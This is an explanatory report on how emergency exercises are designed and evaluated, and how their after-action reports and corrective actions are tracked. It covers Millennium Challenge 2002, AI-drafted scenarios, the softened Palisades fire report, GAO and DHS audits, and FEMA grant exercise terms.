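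| Terrorists could not shoot down an airliner carrying blue's forces | The staff could not stop or change the computer run for blue's deployment | Moderate to significant |
| From July 29, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave guidance to red's chief of staff | Red's positions had to match the live events | Very significant |
| Red could not use chemical weapons | Their use did not fit the red commander's character | Significant |
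| Red's forces on two of four islands had to surrender | Blue could not gather enough strength to attack all four | Moderate |

Van Riper's job was to surprise the blue force, but his team in effect needed the control staff's permission to do so. The team asked for the airliner attack, event 12468 on the MSEL, and the control staff refused.

Under the director's guidance, controllers had red's air defense units switch on their radars so that blue could find and destroy them. Blue failed to find the red commander in the simulation, and from August 5 staff scripted his location every day until his planned death on August 9.

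Van Riper considered some of the problems minor. He thought, for example, that three changes to the night rules in three days would have only a minimal effect on the assessment. This makes his stronger judgments more credible, although he had an obvious stake in the dispute.

### The dispute, and the organizers' defense

The argument became public in August 2002, when Van Riper called the event "rigged" in the *Army Times* and said he had quit as red commander midway through, according to Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002). General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the money had been well spent.

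Kernan gave a fuller defense at a press briefing on September 17, 2002 (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*). He mainly argued that Millennium Challenge was an experiment and that Van Riper had treated it as an exercise. The command wanted to know whether new headquarters, planning methods and communications would work, and it had to test all of them in the time available. It had some transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If red had contaminated the landing zones in a real operation, commanders would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the troops in the experiment could do neither.

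He also had an explanation for the sunken fleet. The live ships had to stay in training lanes near the shore, and the simulation moved their virtual counterparts to match. This put the fleet much closer to red's missiles than the Navy would normally have allowed. Staff had also turned off some of the ships' simulated defenses because the software kept attacking commercial traffic.

*Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002) used the label "experiment" six days before the start, so Kernan did not invent it afterward as an excuse. But he had also used the phrase "free play" and told reporters that he regretted it.

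The two generals agreed on most of the facts. Kernan accepted that the staff had barred chemical weapons and forced blue into a raid before it was ready, but he denied that anyone had decided the results in advance. However, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, his command acknowledged in its after-action review that it had constrained free play to give blue a win.

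Kernan's explanation justifies many of the constraints, but not using the constrained part of the event as evidence that the new concepts would defeat an enemy. Red was ordered to switch on its radars, and even if there was a good reason for the order, the event did not show whether blue could have found the radars otherwise.

An outside review, the Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003), supports this distinction. It covers the results of Millennium Challenge but not the exercise's design or conduct, and the task force heard those results in short presentations. The task force was persuaded that a small group of specialists could quickly turn one service's headquarters into an effective joint one, and that shared planning tools had worked. It was less persuaded by claims about operations that depended on the enemy's behavior, and could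 not tell how far red had been able to threaten blue's access to the region.

This is roughly what one would expect from a scripted event. Staff can test a headquarters or a video link without an opponent who chooses their own moves, just as Central City can test its alert system without a real spill. But staff need an opponent who can win to find out whether a plan would work against someone trying to defeat it.

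The task force recommended smaller and more frequent experiments, with "aggressive and competent" red teams challenging the concepts at every step. Kernan said he would prefer to test many such concepts in simulation, where staff can reset the situation and try again without wasting troops' time.

Emergency planners could divide the work similarly, using a free-play game to look for weaknesses in a plan and then a scripted exercise to check whether staff can carry out the improved version. If they need both in one event, they should agree beforehand on when controllers may overrule the red team, and log each override. Evaluators could then leave the affected results out of their ratings.

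### AI-written scenarios and AI opponents

A good script takes time to write, and small governments have few people to do it. The Center for Internet Security's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025) recommends that state, local, tribal and territorial governments use generative AI for tabletop exercises on cyber and physical emergencies. The center expects this to make scenarios quicker to produce and easier to tailor, but warns that users must supply detailed data and instructions to get useful results.

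The center's summary of the paper gives no measurements of the time saved or the quality of the scenarios. The time saved is easy to believe, since a language model can draft 50 injects in a few minutes, but quality is less certain. A model that has not seen Central City's annex might write an expected response that contradicts it, and an evaluator could then mark the duty officer down for correctly following it. Planners should also think carefully before giving a commercial service details of their city's weak points.

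A language model could also play the opponent. A city that cannot afford a red team could then run the same game ten times against different strategies, and the model could respond to moves that no planner had foreseen. The game would still need a separate umpire, because a model that chose its moves and decided whether they worked could make almost any plan fail. The model's moves might also be well written but unrealistic, which inexperienced players would find hard to notice.

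A fair test would have similar blue teams defend the same plan, some against experienced human red teams and others against a model. Specialists who did not know which kind of opponent each team had faced could then count the real weaknesses each opponent exposed. They could compare AI-written and human-written injects in the same way, and also record how long planners spent correcting each script.

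## The after-action report and the improvement plan

By the end of Central City's functional exercise, evaluators knew that two schools had received advice that contradicted the public alert. To fix the problem, the city still had to record it, get the organizations involved to accept the finding, and assign one of them to act on it. This work leads to the after-action report and improvement plan (AAR/IP).

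### From the end of play to the final document

FEMA describes five steps:

1. Hotwash. As soon as play ends, an experienced facilitator leads the players in a discussion of what went well and badly. Players can explain their decisions, and they fill in feedback forms.
2. Debrief. Controllers and evaluators hold their own meeting, where each describes the part of the exercise they watched.
3. Draft. The evaluation team analyzes its evidence and writes a draft. The exercise director sends this to the participating organizations, whose senior leaders or their deputies review and confirm the findings.
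4. After-action meeting. The organizations revise the draft and try to agree on strengths, weaknesses, corrective actions, owners and deadlines.
5. Final AAR/IP. Everyone involved receives the finished document, and each organization begins reporting its progress to its leaders.

The planning team decides how long the document should be, so a drill might need only a page or two.

A hotwash catches details that people would forget within a week. In Central City, it lets the police explain that they never saw the alert. But players are tired, and some of the organizations that could explain a problem may not be there. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2008 salmonella outbreak in Alamosa County, Colorado. Laboratory tests quickly identified the bacterium, but officials took almost two weeks to trace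 it to the city's water supply. Their hotwash did not address the causes of this delay. A wider group later met with a facilitator and found that communication between the health authorities and the drinking water agency had been part of the problem.

### What a usable finding contains

FEMA recommends that each finding include the issue, a brief analysis and the impact. The table shows a vague version and a usable version of Central City's finding about the schools.

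| Part | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Communication with schools needs improvement. | Police told two of three schools to evacuate, but the public alert told everyone to stay indoors. |
| Analysis | Agencies should coordinate better. | Police had not seen the alert. The communications annex requires matching instructions but gives nobody the job of sharing the wording. |
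| Impact | This could cause confusion. | In a real spill, children at two schools would probably have gone outside into the gas. |

After-action reports often contain vague findings. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012), in *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, reviewed 91 reports on the response to hurricanes and the 2009–2010 H1N1 flu pandemic, mostly from state and local health departments. Many of the recommendations were too general to carry out. One agency, for example, wanted to "create a robust crisis emergency response communication plan" but did not say what the plan would contain. Many reports also lacked examples of what had gone wrong.

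The usable version leads fairly directly to a corrective action: within 30 days, the emergency manager will amend the annex so that the duty officer sends the text of every alert to police, schools and the public at the same time. At the next exercise, evaluators will check that every school has matching instructions within five minutes of the alert.

FEMA also suggests stating how likely the problem is to recur and what would happen if nobody acted, which helps leaders choose between fixes. For instance, if the city's nursing homes depend on the same phone calls from police, the annex should probably come before a new radio.

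Strengths belong in the report too. Stoto and colleagues cite a study of Israeli soldiers on a navigation course, in which those who reviewed both their successes and their failures each day benefited more than those who reviewed only their failures. Central City could record that its alert went out on time partly because the duty officer had authority to approve it. If it doesn't, a future manager might remove that authority without knowing that it helped.

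### FEMA's model corrective action

FEMA wants corrective actions, like objectives, to be SMART. Its example is Central City's seminar to clear up confusion over roles at chemical spills. The city should finish planning the seminar by September 1, 2020, and identify everyone it needs to invite by September 15.

These deadlines are in the wrong order. The agenda depends on which organizations are confused, but the city would finish planning two weeks before it knew who was coming. FEMA also gives no date for the seminar itself, so the city could meet both deadlines without ever holding it. No specific person is responsible for the work.

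More seriously, the example has no measure of success. The city could hold the seminar and close the action even if everyone who attended was still confused. FEMA probably did not intend this, since it asks organizations in the same chapter to have a system for validating completed actions. But busy planners are likely to copy the example.

A seminar may also be the wrong solution, depending on the cause. Savoia and colleagues found that confusion over roles was the most common problem in running emergency operations, accounting for 42 of 179 statements. Some staff did not know their roles well. In other cases, different sections of an operations center had overlapping jobs, or new staff worked as supervisors. A seminar can help people who don't know the plan, but if the plan gives two organizations the same job, someone has to change the plan.

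Here is a better version of the corrective action. The details are hypothetical, and the days count from early June, as FEMA's do.

| Element | FEMA's example | Rewritten action |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Confusion among organizations that respond to spills | Fire and police each thought the other would decide whether to evacuate nearby homes |
| Owner | None named | Deputy fire chief |
| Action | Hold a seminar | Agree who decides, put it in the emergency plan, and explain it at a seminar |
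| Deadlines | Finish planning by day 90; identify participants by day 105 | Change the plan by day 30; invite participants by day 45; finish planning by day 75; hold the seminar by day 105 |
| Measure | None | By day 165, supervisors on every shift say who does each of ten jobs at a spill, and each gets at least nine right |
| Retest | None | By day 210, a short functional exercise with a different spill, including supervisors who missed the seminar; fire and police both follow the new rule on evacuation |

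The questions take each supervisor perhaps ten minutes, so they can quickly reveal that a seminar has failed. They can't show whether supervisors will remember the answers under pressure, so the city also needs the retest. Including people who missed the seminar shows whether the new rule has spread beyond those who attended.

One objection is that the deputy fire chief can make sure a seminar is held, but not that it works. An owner who expects blame for a failed retest also has a reason to make the retest easy. Someone else should therefore design it, and a failure should keep the corrective action open without counting against the owner.

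### Lessons identified and lessons learned

Central City identifies a lesson when it writes a correct finding, but it hasn't learned the lesson until its staff, including those who were not at the exercise, reliably act differently. Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, argue that emergency services often use the phrase "lessons learned" for lessons they have only identified. They reviewed reports on large incidents from the previous two decades and spent a day questioning 11 experienced incident managers. Command, communications, planning, resources and public relations came up repeatedly.

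Donahue and Tuohy divide learning into five steps:

1. Identify the lesson.
2. Understand its cause.
3. Devise a new way of working.
4. Practice it.
5. Make it a lasting part of how the organization works.

They found weaknesses at every step, but the link between the last two seemed especially weak. Agencies practiced a new procedure a little and assumed they had solved the problem. In the next emergency, staff who did not yet trust the procedure went back to old habits. A chief from Oklahoma City recalled that responders thought they had learned from the 1995 bombing, but had the same problems in the next major incident.

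FEMA's seminar gets Central City to the third step at most. The rewritten version adds some practice, but one successful retest would be only early evidence of lasting change.

Donahue and Tuohy's study was exploratory, and its explanations rest heavily on the opinions of 11 people. Recurring subjects are also weak evidence of recurring mistakes. "Communications", for example, covers both a hurricane knocking down a radio tower and a duty officer failing to share an alert, and almost any large emergency will involve some communications problem.

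More telling evidence comes from organizations that did not carry out a specific recommendation and later faced a similar disaster. *Los Angeles County after-action report identifies missteps in Palisades Fire* (Abel, 2026) describes one such case. An independent review for the county of the January 2025 Palisades and Eaton fires found that some recommendations from the 2018 Woolsey fire had never taken effect.

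But emergency services can learn quickly. The managers told Donahue and Tuohy that police tactical teams across the country changed their response to active shooters within 18 months of the 1999 Columbine school shooting. They credited public pressure, the local police's admission that they had handled the shooting badly, and rapid distribution of the new procedure. By contrast, it took five years and many deaths for fire departments to establish rapid intervention teams, which stand by to rescue trapped firefighters.

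Stoto and colleagues report that an analysis of 46 studies from various fields found that reviews or debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with a control group. The measures of performance included simulators, games and job appraisals. This is a good reason to hold a hotwash, but weaker evidence that a city will fix its emergency plan after writing a report. Stoto and colleagues knew of no systematic research on the effect of after-action reviews in public health emergencies.

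### What people are willing to write down

An organization can't learn from a problem that its report leaves out. FEMA wants the after-action meeting to reach "final consensus", which gives every participant some influence over the wording. In Central City, the police might ask to replace "police told two schools to evacuate" with "agencies experienced messaging challenges". The others might accept the new wording to avoid an argument, and the report would no longer show why the annex needs to change.

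But the meeting also corrects mistakes. The evaluators may not have known, for example, that the police never received the alert. Separate reports by each agency can be worse, since Donahue and Tuohy found that they often conflict, with no independent way to establish which is right. Organizations are probably also more likely to carry out actions they have agreed to.

Battalion Chief Kenneth Cook wrote the Los Angeles Fire Department's report on the Palisades fire. In August 2025 he sent it to the interim fire chief and asked for a few people to suggest edits. Others then edited it for two months without him, according to FireRescue1, a news site for firefighters. The fire killed 12 people, so the pressure was much greater than after an exercise.

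Tchekmedyian and Pringle, in *‘Highly unprofessional': LAFD wildfire after-action report author rejects final draft*, describe what changed across seven drafts:

- Cook had written that the decision not to send out all available crews before the fire "did not align" with department policy. The published version praised the number of engines sent as "above and beyond" the standard.
- The section on "failures" became "primary challenges".
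- The editors removed a passage about crews who waited more than an hour for an assignment, and another about violations of national firefighter safety guidelines.

Cook refused to endorse the result, though he accepted that some changes might be necessary to reduce the risk of lawsuits. *LAFD chief admits Palisades Fire report was softened to protect leadership* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the department had set up a "crisis management workgroup" whose most pressing subject was the report. A public relations firm also suggested edits, according to FireRescue1. Mayor Karen Bass denied any cover-up on her part.

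In a statement about its *Palisades After-Action Review Report* (2025), the LAFD described drafts as working documents that reviewers refine. Most reports are refined this way, but the edits to this one nearly reversed the impression that the drafts gave of a central decision. In January 2026, a new fire chief admitted that the editing had reduced criticism of the department's leaders.

Cook's original wording would not have addressed every complaint about the report. Critics also said the report did not examine an earlier fire that reignited and became the Palisades fire. A later independent investigation found that the department had ignored warnings that the earlier fire might reignite, according to FireRescue1's *LAFD admits failures in Palisades Fire response after independent report* (2026).

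Exercise reports also carry some legal risk. Suppose Central City records that nobody is assigned to share alerts with schools, does nothing about it, and then has a real spill that injures children. A lawyer could use the report to argue that the city knew about the danger. Fixing the annex would protect both the city and the children much better than the vaguer report this risk might tempt the city to write.

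Donahue and Tuohy propose a law that would exempt such reports from freedom of information requests and restrict their use in lawsuits, regulatory enforcement and personnel decisions. Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. But the *Los Angeles Times* obtained the Palisades drafts through a public records request, and a broad exemption could have kept the edits secret. In *Councilwoman Rodriguez Responds to Los Angeles Times Reporting on LAFD After-Action Report*, Monica Rodriguez argued that these reports exist partly to hold leaders accountable. She said accountability becomes optional when a department writes its own report under political appointees.

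There is some evidence that people reflect less when they fear blame. Stoto and colleagues cite a study of pilots' reports of dangerous incidents. Pilots who expected to be held accountable were less likely to consider how events could have gone differently. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study said responders avoid exercises because evaluators often have a correct answer in mind, don't reveal it, and criticize players who choose something else.

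A no-fault setting therefore makes sense for exercises, where nobody gets hurt and naming individuals adds little. FEMA already asks evaluators to work in a "non-attribution environment". After a fatal disaster, the public has a stronger claim to know which leaders made which decisions, so a separate investigation should probably examine personal responsibility.

A no-fault report can still be specific. Organizations could seek consensus on corrective actions but let the evaluators decide what the report states as fact, and any organization that disagreed could attach a reply. Central City's police could then add a paragraph explaining that nobody had sent them the alert, and the evaluators' sentence about the two schools would stay unchanged.

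## Tracking corrective actions, and what audits found

Central City's emergency manager has 30 days to amend the communications annex, and someone should check on day 31 that the annex has changed. A city can track a few dozen corrective actions like this one in a spreadsheet with columns for the problem, owner, deadline, status and evidence.

The federal government has a harder job, because many of its corrective actions involve several departments that can't give each other orders. Since 2003 it has built a series of databases to track these actions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examined how agencies used the databases and found many missing reports and little proof that completed actions had fixed the problems.

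### The tracking systems

The table covers the main systems. Its details come from GAO's *National Preparedness* reports of 2009 and 2020, and a 2011 audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, *FEMA's Progress in Implementing the Remedial Action Management Program*.

| System and starting year | What it recorded | Who could use it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial Action Management Program, 2003 | Problems, lessons and best practices from FEMA's own disasters and exercises | About 70 database users at its height | The server failed in May 2010 |
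| Secure Portal, 2004 | Exercise plans, after-action reports and improvement plans | Federal and state exercise managers | FEMA announced a replacement in February 2009 |
| Lessons Learned Information Sharing, 2004 | Lessons and after-action reports that officials chose to submit | Emergency responders and homeland security officials | It took over FEMA's lessons and best practices in 2010 |
| Corrective Action Program system, 2007 | Corrective actions, with their owners and progress | Federal, state and local exercise participants | It took over FEMA's list of problems in 2010, and FEMA required it for national exercises from 2012 |
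| Issue Resolution System, 2022 | Problems and best practices from major disasters | FEMA staff | It became FEMA's official record for reviews of major disasters |

In the Remedial Action Management Program, FEMA's regional offices held a review near the end of a disaster operation, and a facilitator entered the results in the database. The program manager sent approved lessons to the 70 or so users, who were the contacts for their offices. FEMA had about 16,000 employees at the time, including its reserve of disaster workers.

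In 2007 a senior official stopped the program's monthly reports to FEMA's leaders, and regional officials took this as a sign that the program was not a priority. In May 2010 FEMA told employees to stop using the database because the agency no longer supported the server. The server failed a few days later, before the program manager had archived the data as planned. By November FEMA had recovered the data but not the software needed to read it.

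The department's Corrective Action Program (CAP) was more ambitious, with nine steps from an evaluator's first observation to a report on the completed action. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned in the Aftermath of Top Officials* (2009) describes the process. Participants in a national exercise agreed on actions, each with a named officer and dates. Interagency committees ranked the actions and assigned them to departments. Each department had to write a plan within 130 days of the exercise. A committee reviewed the plan before the department carried it out.

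The department also judged whether its own action had worked, using measures from its own plan. It probably knew the work best, but judging itself made it easy to close an action that had achieved little. A later exercise could be a better check, and the CAP process gives it as an example of how to validate an action.

Federal agencies did not have to use CAP at first. The Homeland Security Council, the White House body that reported on exercises for senior officials, did not use it. The system also left out corrective actions from real disasters.

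The Lessons Learned Information Sharing site stored and shared lessons but could not show whether anyone had acted on them. Officials called it their main way of sharing lessons from Top Officials (TOPOFF), a series of large national exercises on terrorist attacks. But the department restricted the TOPOFF after-action reports to official use and lent them to a limited number of agencies. To reach more people, FEMA invited officials from 56 states and territories to a one-day conference on the 2007 exercise, and participants from 26 attended or watched online.

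FEMA offers templates for HSEEP exercises on its Preparedness Toolkit website. Organizations can use a template to assign a corrective action an owner and a deadline, but someone still has to follow up on it. There appear to be no public figures on how often organizations follow up.

### Five audits, 2009 to 2021

The inspector general's review of TOPOFF and GAO's first audit both came out in April 2009. The latest of the five, GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), covers a decade of exercises on disease outbreaks and biological attacks.

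| Audit | What the auditors examined | Recommendations and their status |
|---|---|---|
| DHS Office of Inspector General, April 2009 | Follow-up to TOPOFF, through interviews, documents and observation of the 2007 exercise | Ten. FEMA agreed with all of them, and all were open at publication. |
| GAO, April 2009 | National preparedness, including visits to six states and 44 of their after-action reports | Eleven. GAO closed ten as implemented and one as not implemented. |
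| DHS Office of Inspector General, January 2011 | The Remedial Action Management Program, through interviews, documents and one observed review | Six. FEMA agreed at least conditionally with all of them, and one was closed at publication. |
| GAO, May 2020 | National preparedness, including FEMA's reviews of disasters since January 2017 | Four, all closed as implemented. |
| GAO, August 2021 | 74 biological exercises from 2009 to 2019, with a closer study of 19 after-action reports | Sixteen, all closed as no longer valid. |

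GAO chose the six states (California, Georgia, Illinois, New York, Texas and Washington) partly for their variety, and its 19 biological reports were not a random sample, so the numbers drawn from them are only examples. The 2011 audit covered lessons and best practices but not the problems recorded in FEMA's database, so it could not show how many of those problems FEMA had solved. The 2020 audit's figures on after-action reviews are for real disasters, not exercises.

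The audit findings include four failures: nobody finishes the report, nobody is responsible for a corrective action, an agency closes an action without proof that it worked, and the same problem appears again in a later exercise. An organization that finishes its reports and assigns every action can still have the last two.

### Reports that nobody finished

FEMA's policy was to review every major disaster. According to GAO, by January 2020 it had completed reviews for 29% of the disasters since January 2017, and reviews for another 43% were pending or in progress. For the remaining 27%, FEMA had not done a review or did not know its status. The agency had no deadline for these reviews, although it gave its urban search and rescue teams 30 days to report after a deployment.

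Reports on exercises were often missing too. GAO obtained after-action reports or similar documents for only 42 of the 74 biological exercises. In some cases the agency had never written a report. In others it could find no record of one, or it lacked the authority to release the report and could not work out who had it.

Reviews can delay a report after it is written, as happened with the fourth TOPOFF exercise, held in October 2007. The report went to a White House committee for review in March 2008, to FEMA for a security review in June, and to the department's headquarters in November. By March 2009, 17 months after the exercise, the department still had not released it. The deadline was six months, and under the rules for national exercises, organizers were not supposed to delay a report to reach consensus on every issue.

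Some states wrote reports but did not share them. Of the 44 state reports in GAO's 2009 audit, only three were in the correct part of FEMA's Secure Portal, and all three came from one state. Officials from the other states blamed technical problems, a lack of staff or unclear guidance. FEMA nevertheless used the portal to calculate what share of federally funded exercises followed HSEEP.

### Actions without an owner

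Only 15 of the 44 state reports had an improvement plan. The other 29 did not list who would do what about their findings. All six states had written at least one plan, so they knew how, but only one included a plan in every report. Only one state said it had a program for tracking corrective actions.

GAO found similar gaps at the top of government. It reviewed four after-action reports that the Homeland Security Council issued between April 2007 and August 2008. One was an unfinished draft, and two did not name the officials responsible for corrective actions. One of those two, on a February 2008 pandemic influenza exercise, recommended that an interagency group work on combining communications with policy but did not name a department or official to make this happen.

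Failing to name a responsible official is probably the easiest of the four failures to fix. FEMA identified officials for nearly all the corrective actions in the council's reports, partly in response to GAO's review. Naming an official takes almost no effort, though that person may still lack the time, money or authority to act.

### Actions closed without proof

A closed action shows only that someone has met the rule for closing it, not that the response has improved. Central City could amend its annex on day 20, mark the action complete, and discover in the next spill that the duty officer still sends alerts only to residents' phones.

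The auditors found little evidence that agencies checked whether their corrective actions had worked. In March 2009, six months after committees had reviewed the actions from the fourth TOPOFF exercise, the CAP system had no updates on them and had produced none of the progress reports meant to confirm that departments had completed them. FEMA also used the system to measure the percentage of corrective actions that agencies had implemented. That percentage would have been unreliable because many actions were missing from the system, and a high figure would not have shown that the actions worked.

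Agencies may often mark corrective actions as complete falsely or prematurely, but none of the five audits measured how often this happens. In 2021, GAO asked agencies what they had done about broad problems but did not check the status of individual actions.

GAO's own recommendations show how the problem can arise. In 2009 it recommended that FEMA make agencies use CAP for national exercises or at least report on their corrective actions. GAO closed this as implemented because a June 2012 plan required agencies to use the system. But the 2009 audit had found that agencies did not always follow existing requirements, so a new one was weak evidence that they would behave differently.

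Another 2009 recommendation was to add lessons from real incidents to CAP. GAO closed it as implemented because of a February 2013 directive, in which FEMA replaced the Remedial Action Management Program with a single agency-wide system for lessons and improvements. The directive required staff to submit corrective actions from disasters to CAP after a working group had considered them. Seven years later, GAO found that FEMA had no formal mechanism for tracking corrective actions from disasters. The 2009 recommendation was about procedures, and FEMA had written some, so its "implemented" status did not mean that FEMA was tracking the actions.

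FEMA launched the Issue Resolution System in June 2022 to fill this gap and planned to add records going back to 2017. GAO closed the recommendation, noting that the system should let staff follow problems to resolution "if fully utilized". Determining whether staff do use it fully would require another audit.

GAO closed the 16 biodefense recommendations for a different reason. It had asked four departments to work through a steering committee and a coordination team to define the capabilities needed for a major biological incident, set exercise priorities, standardize reports and look for recurring problems. As GAO later described, the committee and team ceased to exist when the White House changed the leadership of biodefense in October 2022. No other body took over their responsibilities, so the recommendations were no longer valid, although the problems behind them had not necessarily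 been solved.

GAO at least publishes its reason for closing each recommendation, so readers can judge the evidence. Central City could copy this by adding two columns to its spreadsheet, one for the date someone finished the action and another for the date someone else saw it work.

### Findings that return

The clearest example of a recurring finding concerns the Homeland Security Advisory System, which set national threat levels after the September 2001 attacks. Participants in the May 2003 TOPOFF exercise were unsure what protective measures each level called for, according to its report. The reports on the April 2005 and October 2007 exercises described much the same confusion. More than 8,500 people took part in the 2005 exercise and more than 10,000 in the 2007 exercise, so finding the same problem again was expensive. The 2005 report contained no corrective actions, because HSEEP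 did not yet require them for TOPOFF.

The White House complained in its February 2006 review of Hurricane Katrina that after-action reports too often "highlight the same problems that do not get fixed".

In biological exercises the pattern is broader but less clear. GAO found 155 areas for improvement in its 19 reports, counting only those that involved two or more federal agencies:

- 54 were about coordinating the response and its resources.
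- 52 were about managing information.
- 22 were about plans, exercises and capabilities.
- 27 were about other subjects, such as public messaging.

These problems appeared throughout the decade and again in the early response to COVID-19, but the categories are so broad that almost any large emergency would produce problems in all of them. For example, trouble coordinating health and safety procedures for Ebola responders in 2014 and a shortage of protective equipment in 2020 could both count as coordination problems, though fixing one would not have fixed the other. Homeland security officials told GAO that preparedness had improved steadily since the 2009 flu pandemic, and they may be right even though serious weaknesses remained.

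Crimson Contagion, a federal exercise held in August 2019, is a closer match. Its scenario was a pandemic caused by a new strain of influenza. The after-action report found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, that states did not know how to request supplies properly, and that protective equipment and ventilators might run short. All three problems appeared in the COVID-19 response a few months later.

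The Department of Health and Human Services said it could not address the findings because it was busy with the pandemic, and FEMA gave a similar explanation. This seems fair for an exercise held so soon before the pandemic. Under the CAP schedule from 2009, a department would have had until late December 2019 just to write its plan for a corrective action. The explanation is weaker for problems that had appeared in earlier exercises. In a 2015 exercise on an anthrax attack, for example, the Defense Department had already found that the government lacked the extra capacity to respond to a biological attack.

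Exercises can also miss a weakness because nobody tests for it, and a tracking system cannot help with a weakness that was never recorded as a finding. Of the 42 biological exercises with documents, 28 had reports that listed the capabilities tested. None of the 28 listed supply chain integrity and security, and only four individual exercises and one series listed logistics and supply chain management.

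### Why agencies do not follow through

FEMA's main explanation was that it had no authority over other bodies. In response to the 2009 audit, its parent department generally agreed with GAO's recommendations but objected to the suggestion that it should hold other agencies and governments accountable. GAO accepted that FEMA was mostly limited to coordination and support, but argued that FEMA still had a responsibility to build a sense of shared accountability and could have agreed on procedures with the Homeland Security Council.

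The department's explanation is convincing for problems like the threat levels. The exercise program's managers said fixing the system required policy decisions beyond their authority, and a better database would not have given them that authority. The explanation is less convincing for FEMA's unfinished disaster reviews, since FEMA could have set deadlines for its own regional offices.

FEMA also had some influence over states through grants. GAO recommended that FEMA add HSEEP requirements to the checklist its grant monitors used. FEMA refused in September 2010, saying that the emphasis on compliance had made HSEEP unwieldy and burdensome. A long checklist might well have produced more paperwork without improving exercises, but FEMA could have asked each state a shorter question, such as which corrective actions were still open after a year and why.

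A shortage of staff explains some of the delays. In 2017 FEMA gave each region one or two advisers to write after-action reviews, and officials said that active disasters often left nobody free to do the work. One state told GAO that it tended to put the next exercise ahead of corrective actions from the last one. This is understandable because an exercise has a fixed date and participants who expect it, while a corrective action can usually wait another month. Running fewer exercises could improve preparedness if staff used the time to fix the problems they had already found.

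The audits contain more evidence about changes in leadership than about staff turnover. FEMA officials said that the department did not approve the report on the fourth TOPOFF exercise before the new administration took office in January 2009. A later reorganization eliminated the biodefense committees. Small organizations probably have similar problems when the person responsible for a corrective action leaves, and assigning the action to a post as well as a person would help.

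Central City can amend an annex with a few hours' work, but it needs a budget to house thousands of disaster survivors. Since 2013, states and cities have given disaster housing and cybersecurity their lowest ratings. Yet from 2013 to 2018 they directed $7.3 billion of $8.3 billion in FEMA preparedness grants to areas they already rated higher. GAO recommended that FEMA determine what closing the gaps would take and report it to Congress. In May 2024 the White House budget office approved a FEMA investment strategy for six of 24 national capability gaps. Congress can use such a strategy to see how much money is needed, but the strategy does not provide funding. FEMA planned to cover the remaining gaps in 2025 and 2026.

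FEMA's rules required a facilitator from another region to lead each disaster review, but one region used its own facilitators about 90% of the time. Program officials blamed a lack of travel funds, though a headquarters official told the DHS Office of Inspector General that the cost was not an overwhelming burden. When the inspector general recommended following the rule, FEMA agreed but drafted new guidance that replaced the requirement with a recommendation that an outsider guide the work together with someone from the office under review. That arrangement may be sensible, but FEMA asked to close the inspector general's recommendation by changing the rule it had agreed to follow.

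Political pressure is another cause. FEMA officials told GAO that people who write after-action reports may face internal pressure not to identify weaknesses. The Los Angeles Fire Department's report on the Palisades fire was a later example. A tracking system may add to the pressure, because a weakness recorded in a database is harder to forget than one only mentioned in a meeting.

Chris Currie, a GAO director, described the problem more generally in Good Morning America's *Government watchdog group warned of 'fragmented' response to a pandemic in 2018*. He said agencies often do not take the concrete action needed to close gaps, and that nobody tracks it later. He also told Federal News Network that there had been no truly comprehensive after-action review following COVID-19.

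FEMA has sometimes followed through on lessons from disasters. After the 2017 hurricanes, its regional office for Puerto Rico updated its response plans, and the agency increased its incident management workforce by 19%. A regional official told the inspector general about an earlier success. After staff learned from several disasters that mobile registration centers should arrive sooner, FEMA sent them earlier or had them ready in later disasters, which helped it register survivors in places without electricity.

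This is one official's account, but it describes a change in what survivors received, which is much better evidence than a closed entry in a database. The case was also unusually favorable, because FEMA controlled the centers and staff could soon try the change in new disasters. Another regional official thought that most lessons would go unused unless FEMA put them into its training courses, because staff have no time to search a database during a disaster.

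## Exercise requirements in federal preparedness grants

FEMA cannot make a state follow HSEEP, but it can attach conditions to grants. The two FEMA grants that matter most for exercises are the Homeland Security Grant Program, which pays for preparedness against terrorism, and the Emergency Management Performance Grant, which helps states run their emergency management agencies. DHS expects to award $1.064 billion through the first, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026). The second totals $337.25 million, according to Sweetspot's grant listing, *Fiscal Year 2026 Emergency Management Performance Grant Program* (2026).

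The conditions reach every state, because the homeland security grant is open to 56 governments (the states, the District of Columbia and five territories) and the department expects to make 56 awards. For most of this money, states must pass at least 80% to local or tribal governments, and they often pass on the HSEEP method too. For example, Wisconsin Emergency Management's *HSGP Local Exercises 2024 (2025) NOFO* offers counties and tribes competitive funding to design, hold and evaluate an exercise, and HSEEP guidelines are part of the program. Waukesha County, which has only one firm exercise on its three-year schedule, could apply.

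### What the grants require in 2026

FEMA's *Preparedness Grants Manual* (2026), published in July, contains the exercise terms for both grants. The table compares them. The performance grant's cost share is the 2025 figure from GrantExec, another grant listing.

| Term | Homeland Security Grant Program | Emergency Management Performance Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's share of the cost | None | Half |
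| Subject of exercises | Must have a connection to terrorism | Any hazard |
| Exercise program | In line with HSEEP | Progressive, and consistent with HSEEP |
| Planning workshop | FEMA points to its guidance but sets no date | FEMA assumes one a year |
| Multi-year schedule (IPP) | Due every year by April 30 | Due every year before January 31 |
| Number and type of exercises | No minimum in the manual | No minimum in the manual |
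| After-action report and improvement plan | Within 90 days of a single exercise or a progressive series | The same |
| After a major disaster | The state can submit its report on the disaster instead | The state can ask FEMA's regional office for an exemption |

In practice, a state complies by filing a schedule each year, running a program that follows HSEEP, and submitting its reports on time. FEMA gives no test for whether a program is "consistent with HSEEP". It describes the main steps, such as consulting senior leaders and choosing priorities from risk assessments and past weaknesses, and highly encourages states to use its report templates. If a state took those steps and used the templates, FEMA would have little basis for finding its program inconsistent with HSEEP.

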